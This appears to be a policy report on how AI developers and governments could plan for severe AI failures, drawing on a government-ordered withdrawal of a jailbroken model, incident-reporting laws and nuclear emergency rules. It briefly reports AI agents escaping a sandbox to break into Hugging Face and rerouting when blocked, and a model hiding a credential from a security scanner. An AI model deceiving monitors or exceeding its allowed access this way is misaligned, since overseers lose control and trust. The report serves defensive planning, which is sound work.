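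Access ended that evening. Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute and recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. The log also does not show how much of that time Anthropic spent deciding how to comply and how much the shutdown itself took. Under five hours is reasonable for complying with a disputed legal order, but it would be far too slow if the model were helping someone attack a power grid. Anthropic would need to rehearse a shutdown to learn how much faster it could be.

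Everyone who used the two models lost them, and Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models kept running. The error message Willison received recommended one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, but customers had to make the change themselves. A program that called Fable by name would stop working until someone edited it or a fallback took over. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the software company Cosmic, reports that Cosmic's fallback moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 automatically with no downtime. Cosmic was advertising its own product, but a fallback is simple enough that any customer with critical work could build one.

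Mythos came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users individually. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a list of organisations to use it again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *The Once and Future Fable 5* puts the number of institutions at more than 100. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order, with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

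The dispute began with a full shutdown and ended with a restriction on one feature. A developer could prepare for such a case by building a stricter mode that refuses nearly all security-related requests, then switching it on within minutes while staff investigate a reported jailbreak. Anthropic already had most of the necessary tools, since it had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

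The government might not have accepted such a compromise in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials used export controls to take the model off the market for everyone. One official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was their aim, a better filter would not have been enough.

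Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. But its example of that class is a jailbreak already doing devastating damage to power grids or banks. A withdrawal trigger should apply earlier, when a jailbreak is powerful and easy to use but nobody has yet used it in an attack.

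Developers must now also plan for withdrawals that someone else orders. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order turned a nominally voluntary review of new models into a requirement, and cites OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, notes that the administration has not published its framework, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers. Although a developer cannot predict an order based on unpublished criteria, it can decide in advance who will interpret one and keep the customer records it would need to comply without cutting off every customer.

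### When hospitals and engineers depend on the model

The June withdrawal was an easy test in one respect, because Fable had been public for only three days and few customers could have discarded what they had used before it. Meta also withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours. O'Brien, Ee and Williams cite both cases in *Deployment corrections* and expect companies to become less willing to pull models as more software depends on them.

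A hospital might start using a model to sort incoming test results by urgency, with staff checking its work against their old method. After a year, it might cancel the old software and move the people who ran it to other jobs. Withdrawing the model would then delay urgent results that same day, and everyone would know who had ordered the shutdown. The harm from leaving it on could be much larger, but it may never happen. An executive choosing under pressure will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

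The June order prompted warnings of this kind. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Nadia Kadhim on possible far-reaching consequences for European hospitals, energy providers and banks. She was describing a risk, not harm that had occurred. Developers also face financial pressure to keep a model available, because withdrawing it may mean owing refunds, breaching service guarantees and losing customers to a less cautious rival.

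A developer's own staff can become dependent on a model too. OpenAI used its models with the strongest hacking skills to find holes in its defences before it resumed training in October 2026. A company that had to switch off such models would lose some of its best tools for investigating the failure. The June order created a similar risk. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from the model could exclude researchers needed to fix it. A developer should therefore make sure that its engineers can still investigate and repair a model using only older models, or without any AI help.

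An older model is also the obvious fallback for customers, but someone has to test it for the same fault. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in the Amazon report. If those findings had been as dangerous as the government believed, sending users to Opus 4.8 would not have removed the danger. In the night-time scenario, where it turns out that the model itself hacked the system to gain computing power, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

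Customers need to test the fallback as well, because instructions written for a newer model may be too long for an older one or produce worse results with it. The developer could move each critical customer to the older model for an hour at an agreed time, perhaps twice a year, and see what breaks. Finding out that a hospital's software cannot make the switch is worth an hour of slightly worse service.

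In a staged shutdown, the developer reduces the harm by first cutting off the riskiest features and the users it knows least about, and leaving critical services until last. To do this, the developer has to know who its customers are. In June, Anthropic lacked one fact about its customers and had to treat them all alike. Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that a limit on certain users is even harder to enforce when other companies host or resell the model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's models.

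But withdrawing the model from critical customers last can be a mistake. That order makes sense when the danger comes from malicious users who cannot break into the approved accounts. If the model itself is misbehaving, the customers who keep it remain exposed. In the night-time scenario, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, who keep receiving corrupted answers for hours. When the fault lies in the model, a plan should move critical customers to their fallback first.

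The developer should follow the same priorities when notifying customers. *Deployment corrections* recommends sorting customers in advance into individual subscribers, businesses and safety-critical users, and contacting the last group first. An email is enough for most subscribers, but a hospital needs a phone call, at any hour, to someone who can start the fallback. If attackers are among the customers, early warning prompts them to finish their attack quickly. The developer may then have to cut access at the same moment it calls the hospital, which is safe only if the fallback starts automatically.

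Contracts can make a withdrawal easier to order by giving the developer the right to restrict a model in an emergency, exempting such restrictions from service guarantees and requiring critical customers to keep a working fallback. Similarly, authorities that close failing banks arrange beforehand for essential services to continue. But a customer can agree to keep a fallback and not have one, so the developer still needs the hour-long test.

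### Why nobody can recall released weights

Every tool in the table works because the developer controls the servers. Once it has published a model's weights, it can delete the download page, change the licence or publish a safer version, but none of this affects the copies that people already have. Users can also remove filters and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

Cloud companies could provide a partial remedy by refusing to host a model known to be dangerous, because they own most of the large computing clusters on which people run AI models at scale. *Deployment corrections* suggests giving these companies a role in detecting and shutting down harmful uses, but says that verifying which models customers run may be difficult. A refusal to host would also not stop someone with enough hardware to run the model themselves.

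Publishing weights is riskier still because a model can become more capable after its release. People find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or get many copies to work together. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can respond by withdrawing a tool or limiting requests. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this, so it has to judge beforehand what the model might be able to do in a year or two with methods nobody has invented yet.

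Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should therefore test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed and after retraining it on harmful tasks. The model's capabilities should also fall well below any level the developer considers catastrophic. The easiest precaution is to offer the model through an API first and release the weights months later, once ordinary use has exposed some problems the tests missed. Because a developer can roll back a model offered through an API, it has less reason to delay an API release, but this is no reason to release weights sooner.

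Weights released by one company can also endanger another's model. *Deployment corrections* describes another scenario, in which attackers use a leaked model to devise jailbreaks for a more capable one that runs on its developer's servers. The attackers produce jailbreaks faster than the developer can block them, so the developer has to withdraw its model completely. Even companies that never publish weights need to follow what others release and test their own defences against it.

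US policy gives the least scrutiny to the releases that are hardest to undo. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the government's framework for testing models before release exempts open-weight models made by American companies. This exemption is defensible only while open models remain clearly less dangerous than the best closed ones. Otherwise, open models need testing most, because the government can still order a company to switch off a model on its servers, as it did in June, but released weights are much harder to withdraw.

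Some customers, though, see an advantage in weights that nobody can recall. After the June order, an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign buyers to hesitate before committing to American AI that Washington might disable. A European hospital with its own copy of a model would not have that worry. A developer that keeps its weights private can promise such customers notice and a tested fallback, but it cannot promise that a government will let it keep either the original model or the fallback running.

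## What laws and published proposals ask a plan to contain

Companies that train the largest AI models must now by law describe how they would respond to a serious incident and report one when it happens. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can meet binding duties under the AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. These texts specify fairly precisely what a developer must tell the authorities and when, but they leave nearly everything about stopping the failure to the developer. Several researchers have published proposals for that part.

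### The legal minimum

The California and New York laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their planning duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their wording is so similar because New York rewrote its law to match California's before the New York law took effect, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The table follows the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), and the EU text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

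| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
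| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| First report | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same as California | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response so far, advice to the authorities |
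| Content of the plan | How the developer "approaches" identifying and responding to incidents | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same | Risk levels and the safeguards for each, who is responsible, withdrawal or recall "as necessary", tracking and reporting of incidents |

Both state laws list ten topics that a published framework must cover, and planning for a failure is one of them. The full text of that item is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Neither law requires the framework to specify who may shut a model down or how quickly, and neither requires an exercise. New York requires the framework to be detailed, which is a small improvement, but a regulator would have to decide how much detail is enough.

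*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company could probably satisfy SB 53's incident response requirement with a few general paragraphs, without scoring much higher on these criteria.

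Both laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. If a company writes that the engineer on duty will stop every copy within ten minutes, it risks a penalty when she takes twenty, whereas it would risk very little by promising "an appropriate response". The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Cooley, they are at most $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Executives might worry more about a public lawsuit over a failed shutdown than about the fine.

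### When an incident becomes reportable

The state laws define most reportable incidents by harm that has already happened. Theft of model weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control.

In the earlier example, an engineer's monitor flagged an agent for uploading a large encrypted file. If the upload finished and the file contained the model's weights, the escape alone would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Read literally, even the 24-hour rule would not apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents that also pose an imminent danger. If the developer learned that the thieves intended to attack a hospital the next day, this part of the law would still not require a report, though other laws might well.

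The exception is deception by a model, which the developer must report even if no one has been harmed. This duty applies if the model used deception to get round controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that a clause like this one determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable.

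Much depends on this one clause, and OpenAI's incidents of 2026 show how hard it would be to apply. The long-running model that disguised a login credential from a security scanner plainly deceived a monitoring tool, but a lawyer could argue that hiding one credential does not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had set out to measure how well its models could hack, so it could plausibly argue that the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour. It probably was not, since the sandbox was supposed to keep the agents in.

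The EU Code deals with both situations far more simply. Its list of serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks and the copying of weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. A developer has to report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. The reporting commitment covers a model's whole life cycle, including the time before it is on the market. A developer subject to all these rules would do well to use the EU's list of incidents for its internal triggers everywhere, so that staff responding to an escaped model don't have to work out whether it has caused an injury as defined by a Californian statute.

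The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. New York's rule is better because a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. Under that rule, the plan should also have staff record who learned what and when, which would help explain delays like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in. The Code's preamble notes that by the time a developer realises an incident was serious, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. Signatories therefore keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

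Meeting these deadlines won't contain an incident, though. The shortest in the table is 24 hours, and an escaped agent can do damage in far less time. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The office must review them and may pass them on, but the reporting provisions give it no role in stopping an incident. The four required items don't include whether the incident is still going on. The Code comes closest to having developers ask for help, because their first report must state what they have done and what they recommend that the authorities do.

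### What the EU Code adds to the plan

The Code also allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" and reassess the risks before proceeding. The American state laws contain no such rule. New York's original act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature removed that ban in the 2026 amendments, along with the requirement for a yearly independent audit.

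Still, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The rule sets no time limit for a withdrawal and does not specify who orders it.

A less conspicuous requirement in the Code may be more useful for contingency planning. Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. That list is nearly a list of triggers, but the Code doesn't require a planned response to each condition, so the developer has to add one. If OpenAI had written next to the no-internet assumption in its September safety case that the run stops when the assumption fails, the reviewers would have had a clear instruction to stop it.

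The Code is also more specific about people, committing signatories to give those responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. It describes, as one accepted way of allocating responsibility, an executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products. This protects a shutdown decision from interference by the person whose project it would stop. However, it doesn't help overnight unless the executive has delegated the authority to someone who is available then.

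Publishing a plan lets attackers read it, and the model can read it too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact whatever would endanger their security or reveal trade secrets, as long as they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. This is reasonable, but the published version of a good containment plan may then be nearly empty, and outsiders will not know whether the missing part is secret or was never written. The EU solves this more neatly by having signatories give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, while the public may get a summary.

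New York could still require more, because the New York State Senate's bill gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules. The bill mentions additional requirements for information after an incident and for "sharing plans and protocols". Large developers will also have to register a contact person and two substitutes to answer the office's inquiries. The financial regulator already handles reports of computer break-ins at banks and insurers, so it may have firmer views than most on what a response plan should contain. It is unclear whether the office will use its power to make rules.

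Developers can do more than the law requires. METR (2025) has drafted a model framework that covers readiness for serious incidents in a separate section from testing and monitoring. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, would lower the threshold for coverage to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level in the state laws. It also says that training may become so efficient that lawmakers will need a threshold based on what models can do. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the current threshold.

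### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 in response to SB 53. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of sabotage by its own models or loss of control over them. It sorts models into tiers by capability. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, so it addresses the topics on California's list that matter most for a contingency plan. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the risks, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

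Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder to enforce. The law still offers some protection, because it also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But anyone who relies on an Anthropic commitment to stop or withdraw a model should check which of the two documents contains it.

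When it announced the framework, Anthropic argued that the new law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning safety commitments, but the evidence so far is less encouraging. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the framework's own list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal. Readers therefore cannot check the changes Anthropic reports. This makes the framework, which has legal force, harder to follow over time than Anthropic's voluntary policy, for which the company has published marked-up comparisons of every revision since version 2.2.

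Zhu also measured the problem across the industry, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. The companies' accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the material independently. The pattern is probably real, since companies left nearly a third of the changes unmentioned even by the lenient count.

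SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but not a list of what changed. A developer could therefore drop a promise to notify cloud companies of an incident within an hour, for example, and justify the new version with a paragraph about keeping up with best practice. A careful developer would publish a list of changes anyway and keep the old versions online.

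Anthropic also describes several ways for employees to raise an alarm, including an emergency alerting and response system, an open forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety policy. It describes the emergency system as being for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services. An engineer who sees an unreleased model behaving strangely inside the company needs an equally fast route. Anthropic may well use the same system for both, but it should tell staff which route to use.

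### Detection, escalation and containment

Published proposals do not offer developers a ready-made plan for severe AI failure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that established incident response covers familiar problems such as data leaks but largely leaves out model theft and misalignment. It calls for standard playbooks, tested in practice, with separate versions for developers, the companies that deploy their models, and regulators. The toolkit in *Deployment corrections* is mainly for models that customers already use.

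A 2025 report from the research institute RAND, by Somani and colleagues, divides the handling of loss-of-control emergencies into detection, escalation and containment. A developer that followed it would settle on warning signs with governments and other companies, agree on whom to alert when those signs appear, and prepare containment measures in advance. The division is a good one, and OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026, supports it because detection worked but escalation failed.

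The threshold for escalation is the hard part of a plan. A nuclear plant can sort an emergency into one of a few classes that local authorities also use, so they know from the class how serious it is. AI developers have no comparable scale for loss of control. If every company invents its own, an official who gets reports from two companies will not know which emergency is worse. If governments impose a scale too early, they may base it on the wrong warning signs. A rough scale that developers revise after each exercise seems better than waiting for a good one.

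*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a preliminary scale that grades events by how severe they are and how long they last. A "deviation" is the mildest grade, "bounded" loss of control is much more serious but can still end, and "strict" loss of control is the extreme case that people may never reverse. The scale is helpful for describing an incident afterwards but harder to apply during one, because responders will know least about how long it will last, which is one of the two criteria.

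The playbook's practical advice concerns prevention and preparation more than rescue. Scientists cannot yet reliably measure whether a model has dangerous inclinations, but a developer can decide where to use the model, which tools and resources the model can reach, and what the model may do. A developer would therefore list the tools, resources and permissions for each important use, remove any the task doesn't need, and keep the list current. Responders could also use the list to identify what to disconnect.

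This advice is supported mostly by argument, though OpenAI has since begun training its frontier models offline, which is close to a trial of it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a list of permissions isn't enough, since the agents' route through the package service would not have been on one. A developer has to test what a model can actually reach, preferably by having someone try. Developers also face commercial pressure against restricting access, since customers pay for agents largely because they can use the customers' files, accounts and tools.

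Gruetzemacher's proposal begins with containment. It includes circuit breakers for accidents and stepwise escalation for adversarial models. To implement both, a company would need limits that stop a run without human approval and a separate series of escalating measures, with a named person assigned to each. It would also need to decide beforehand how responders will communicate if the model may be reading their messages.

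Trading halts work partly because price swings do not adapt to get around them. The incidents of 2026 were neither clearly accidental nor clearly adversarial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evident plan to undermine OpenAI, so in that sense the failure was accidental. Yet when OpenAI closed one route to the internet, the agents found another, as an adversary would. A circuit breaker that resets automatically would have been unsuitable, because the same behaviour would have resumed after each reset.

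It seems safer to keep the automatic stop for both kinds of failure and drop the automatic restart. Stopping quickly does little harm if the failure was an accident, and restarting requires the kind of judgement that Gruetzemacher reserves for adversaries. But frequent false alarms would leave a lot of work waiting for approval, and staff who approve forty restarts a day will stop reading the requests. The automatic stop also needs a practised manual substitute, as OpenAI's slow response on September 20 showed.

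### Plans that other parties can see

All of these measures become much less effective once the model is running on someone else's machines. Mengesha's registry of planned responses addresses that situation. A developer might state, for example, that if it finds its weights on a cloud provider's servers, it will call a given number, prove its identity in a given way and ask the provider to freeze the account. The provider would state what proof it needs before freezing a paying customer's account. Comparing the two entries would quickly show whether they are compatible.

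Mengesha notes that existing policies are mainly inward-looking and treat each hazard separately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have nevertheless agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI told the institute that it was also developing response protocols specific to AI safety incidents. But the forum's agreement does not cover members' plans for responding to dangers, as the registry would, and the details of how the agreement works in practice are unclear.

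Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, so the case for it rests on analogy and on the plausible idea that people coordinate better if they have talked beforehand. It could also lead developers to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic has noted that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. If several companies registered conditions like that, each could see from the others' entries that a single defector would release them all from their required safeguards. Entries about containment carry less of this risk than entries about competition, which is a reason to begin with containment. The registry would also need a full history of changes, because developers often revise their frameworks without pointing out what they have weakened. Some entries would have to stay confidential, because a thief who read them would know exactly how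 long he had before an account was frozen.

In China, the state leads from the start. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers disasters of all kinds and gives governments duties in four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Authorities grade most emergencies on a four-level scale, and higher levels of government handle the more serious ones. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks it covers. Officials would therefore have general powers to take charge if a model escaped from a Chinese developer, whereas California would at most require a developer there to report the escape.

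That is an advantage when the danger has spread beyond the developer's premises. But a law written for floods, epidemics and factory explosions cannot specify which model behaviour belongs on which level, so the official would depend on the developer's engineers to explain it. Command from above may also make a company slower to admit a problem it hopes to fix by itself. And a plan can mention AI without anyone being able to carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on several separate points, including whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether they have reviewed real incidents. A developer's board could assess its own company on the same points.

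### Clymer's plan for a developer in a race

An emergency may also be too large for any single shutdown to fix. For example, a developer might conclude that it can't make its next models safe, while its rivals continue building theirs. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) works through this problem for Magma, an imaginary AI developer that wants to reduce the danger from AI.

Magma scales up its models aggressively until AI begins to meaningfully speed up its own research. Meanwhile, it devotes most of its safety effort to warning the outside world, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and preparing much stronger security. It then aims either to hand its research over to AI systems that it has good grounds to trust or to join other developers in a long, coordinated slowdown. If it can do neither, Clymer includes the option that Magma "self-destructs" by giving up its place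 at the frontier.

Few other plans seriously consider the company's own exit, which is the main reason to read this one. It is a thought experiment, so the supporting evidence is thin. It relies heavily on the assumption that a developer at the front of the race can do more good than one that slowed down earlier, and critics can answer that every company in the race believes this about itself. Since Clymer wrote, OpenAI's use of agents to search its defences has given some support to the idea of AI doing safety work. However, engineers could check those results by seeing whether the agents got out, and it would be much harder to justify trusting a model's judgement on whether its successor is safe.

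The main weakness of Clymer's plan as a contingency plan is that it has no clear trigger for the last option. There will nearly always be one more experiment that might still achieve the first outcome, or one more meeting that might achieve the second, and employees and investors will have strong reasons to wait for it. A company that took the last option seriously would have to write down, while its leaders can still think calmly, which results would convince them that neither outcome was achievable, and who outside management would judge whether those results had occurred.

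## Emergency planning at nuclear power plants

Since 1980, American nuclear plants have had to keep a written list of conditions that trigger an emergency declaration. Most are instrument readings. When one of the conditions is met, the shift manager has minutes to declare an emergency and tell the authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, introduced the system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where almost three hours passed between the first fault and the first declaration.

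### Three Mile Island

According to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a pump that supplied water to the steam generators stopped shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to believe wrongly that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

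Managers declared a site emergency shortly before seven, after radiation alarms had gone off inside the plant, and a general emergency at 7:24. Radiation alarms warn late in an accident like this, because they go off after the loss of cooling has already caused damage.

The worst confusion over advice to the public came two days later. NRC headquarters heard of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem per hour, which happened to match a figure a staff member had just calculated for people near the plant. The calculation mistakenly assumed that certain gas tanks had filled and were releasing their contents. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* describes how officials decided to recommend an evacuation without confirming the reading or finding out whether it came from the ground or a helicopter. The official who telephoned Pennsylvania's emergency director apparently chose the distance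 of 10 miles downwind himself.

The NRC's chairman then told Governor Dick Thornburgh that no evacuation was necessary. Thornburgh advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors, and later advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. None of the communities within five miles had an emergency plan, and about 40 percent of the people within 15 miles left on their own initiative. By Sunday, residents were flooding county emergency offices with calls, but the President's Commission found that useful information from the state had practically stopped. The governor no longer invited the state's emergency director to his briefings.

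Little radiation escaped, so the confusion harmed the public more than the radiation did. The utility, the state and the NRC all had people who could have advised residents, but nobody had decided beforehand whose advice to follow.

### The sixteen standards

The NRC rewrote its rules the next year in *Emergency Planning* (1980). The current text is in *Emergency plans* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before a new reactor can operate at full power, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency. The NRC assesses the plant's plan, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses state and local plans.

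The plans have to meet 16 standards. Several require the plant to define the duties of the staff on shift "unambiguously", keep enough of them there at all times, train everyone who may have to help, and arrange for reinforcements. Others cover communication, including the content of the first messages to authorities and the public, which planners must settle in advance. Further standards cover equipment, radiation monitoring, medical care, protective actions such as evacuation, and eventual recovery. The plant must also run exercises and correct the deficiencies they reveal.

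The rules also cover a state or county that refuses to take part. This happened at Shoreham, a plant on Long Island whose neighbours doubted that anyone could evacuate the island in time. Since a 1987 rule change, a utility can submit its own plan for the surrounding area, and the NRC may presume that officials would generally follow it in a real emergency. Shoreham never entered commercial operation. The presumption helps the utility, but officials who have never rehearsed a plan will probably carry it out badly. An AI developer would be making the same presumption if its plan relied on a cloud company that had never agreed to help.

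### From a reading to a telephone call

One of the 16 standards requires a common scale of emergencies based on the state of the plant's systems as well as radiation. American plants use four classes. The table shows how a typical plant classifies a loss of the alternating current (AC) that runs its safety equipment.

| Class | Meaning | Loss of power that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining, but nobody outside needs to act | No power from the grid for 15 minutes |
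| Alert | A substantial decline in safety, actual or possible | Only one source of AC power left for 15 minutes |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failure, actual or likely, of functions that protect the public | No AC power from any source for 15 minutes |
| General Emergency | Core damage under way or imminent, and the containment building may fail | No AC power, and little prospect of restoring it before the plant's ability to cope runs out |

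Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid at two in the morning and its diesel generators fail to start. The meters on the emergency supply lines read zero. The shift manager checks a chart, which classifies this condition as a Site Area Emergency if it lasts 15 minutes. Appendix E of the NRC's licensing regulations requires the plant to assess the indications and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of their becoming available. The two 15-minute periods run concurrently, so at 2:15, with the meters still at zero, the shift manager declares a Site Area Emergency.

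The plant then has 15 minutes, until 2:30, to notify the state and local authorities. The caller reads from a prepared form that lists the emergency class, whether radiation is escaping and what the plant recommends. The plant must also notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration. If the shift manager concludes that power will not return in time, the emergency becomes a General Emergency and the plant has to recommend protective actions, such as evacuating the nearest areas. State or local officials decide whether to follow the recommendation, then alert the public.

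The shift manager can declare an emergency without knowing why the generators failed or getting permission from an executive, and the repair crew can work on the generators while someone else makes the calls. Declaring an Unusual Event, the lowest class, requires little of the company beyond a few telephone calls and some paperwork, so a manager has less reason to wait for certainty than if the only choices were to say nothing or raise a general alarm.

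Plants also classify accidents by the state of three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. In the usual scheme, the loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency. The loss of two, with the loss or potential loss of the third, is a General Emergency. Plants can therefore declare a more serious emergency before anyone is hurt, whereas California's AI law requires developers to report an escaped model only once it has caused death or injury.

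### Exercises with marks

Each plant has to hold a large exercise every two years, with smaller drills in between. The exercises used to be annual. Virginia Electric Power Company asked for the longer interval in 1992, and the NRC adopted it in a 1996 rule. FEMA evaluates the outside authorities, and NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff.

The NRC also has plants track how often their staff correctly and promptly classify an emergency, issue the notification, and recommend measures to protect the public. If the success rate over two years falls below 90 percent, the plant can expect closer inspection. This rate is much more informative than a certificate that an exercise took place.

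Such a score doesn't measure whether the plan suits the accident that eventually happens. No American plant has declared a General Emergency since Three Mile Island, so there is almost nothing to compare the scores with. Plants write their own scenarios, and for years these tended to follow the same course, leading to a large release of radiation, so staff could learn to expect the next step. Since 2011 the rules have required more variety, including attacks on the plant and accidents with little or no release.

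Practice probably makes people faster at classifying an emergency and making calls, because these are skills that drills measure directly. The evidence that drills reduce harm in a real nuclear accident is much weaker. Japan held national nuclear drills every year before 2011, but the commission its parliament set up after Fukushima criticised them for leaving out severe accidents and combined disasters.

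### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami hit that was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. It flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment, and the batteries for some of the reactors.

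Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to produce heat and needs cooling for a long time. Staff at Fukushima collected car batteries to power their instruments and used fire engines to pump in water. They could not restore cooling in time, and three cores melted.

In 2008, the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible but had not built defences against it. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers also did not need to consider a long loss of all AC power, because the power lines or generators could be expected to be repaired. Both the sea defences and that assumption failed. The plan contained little that was useful in a situation its writers had ruled out, and BP's oil spill plan before the Deepwater Horizon blowout had the same fault.

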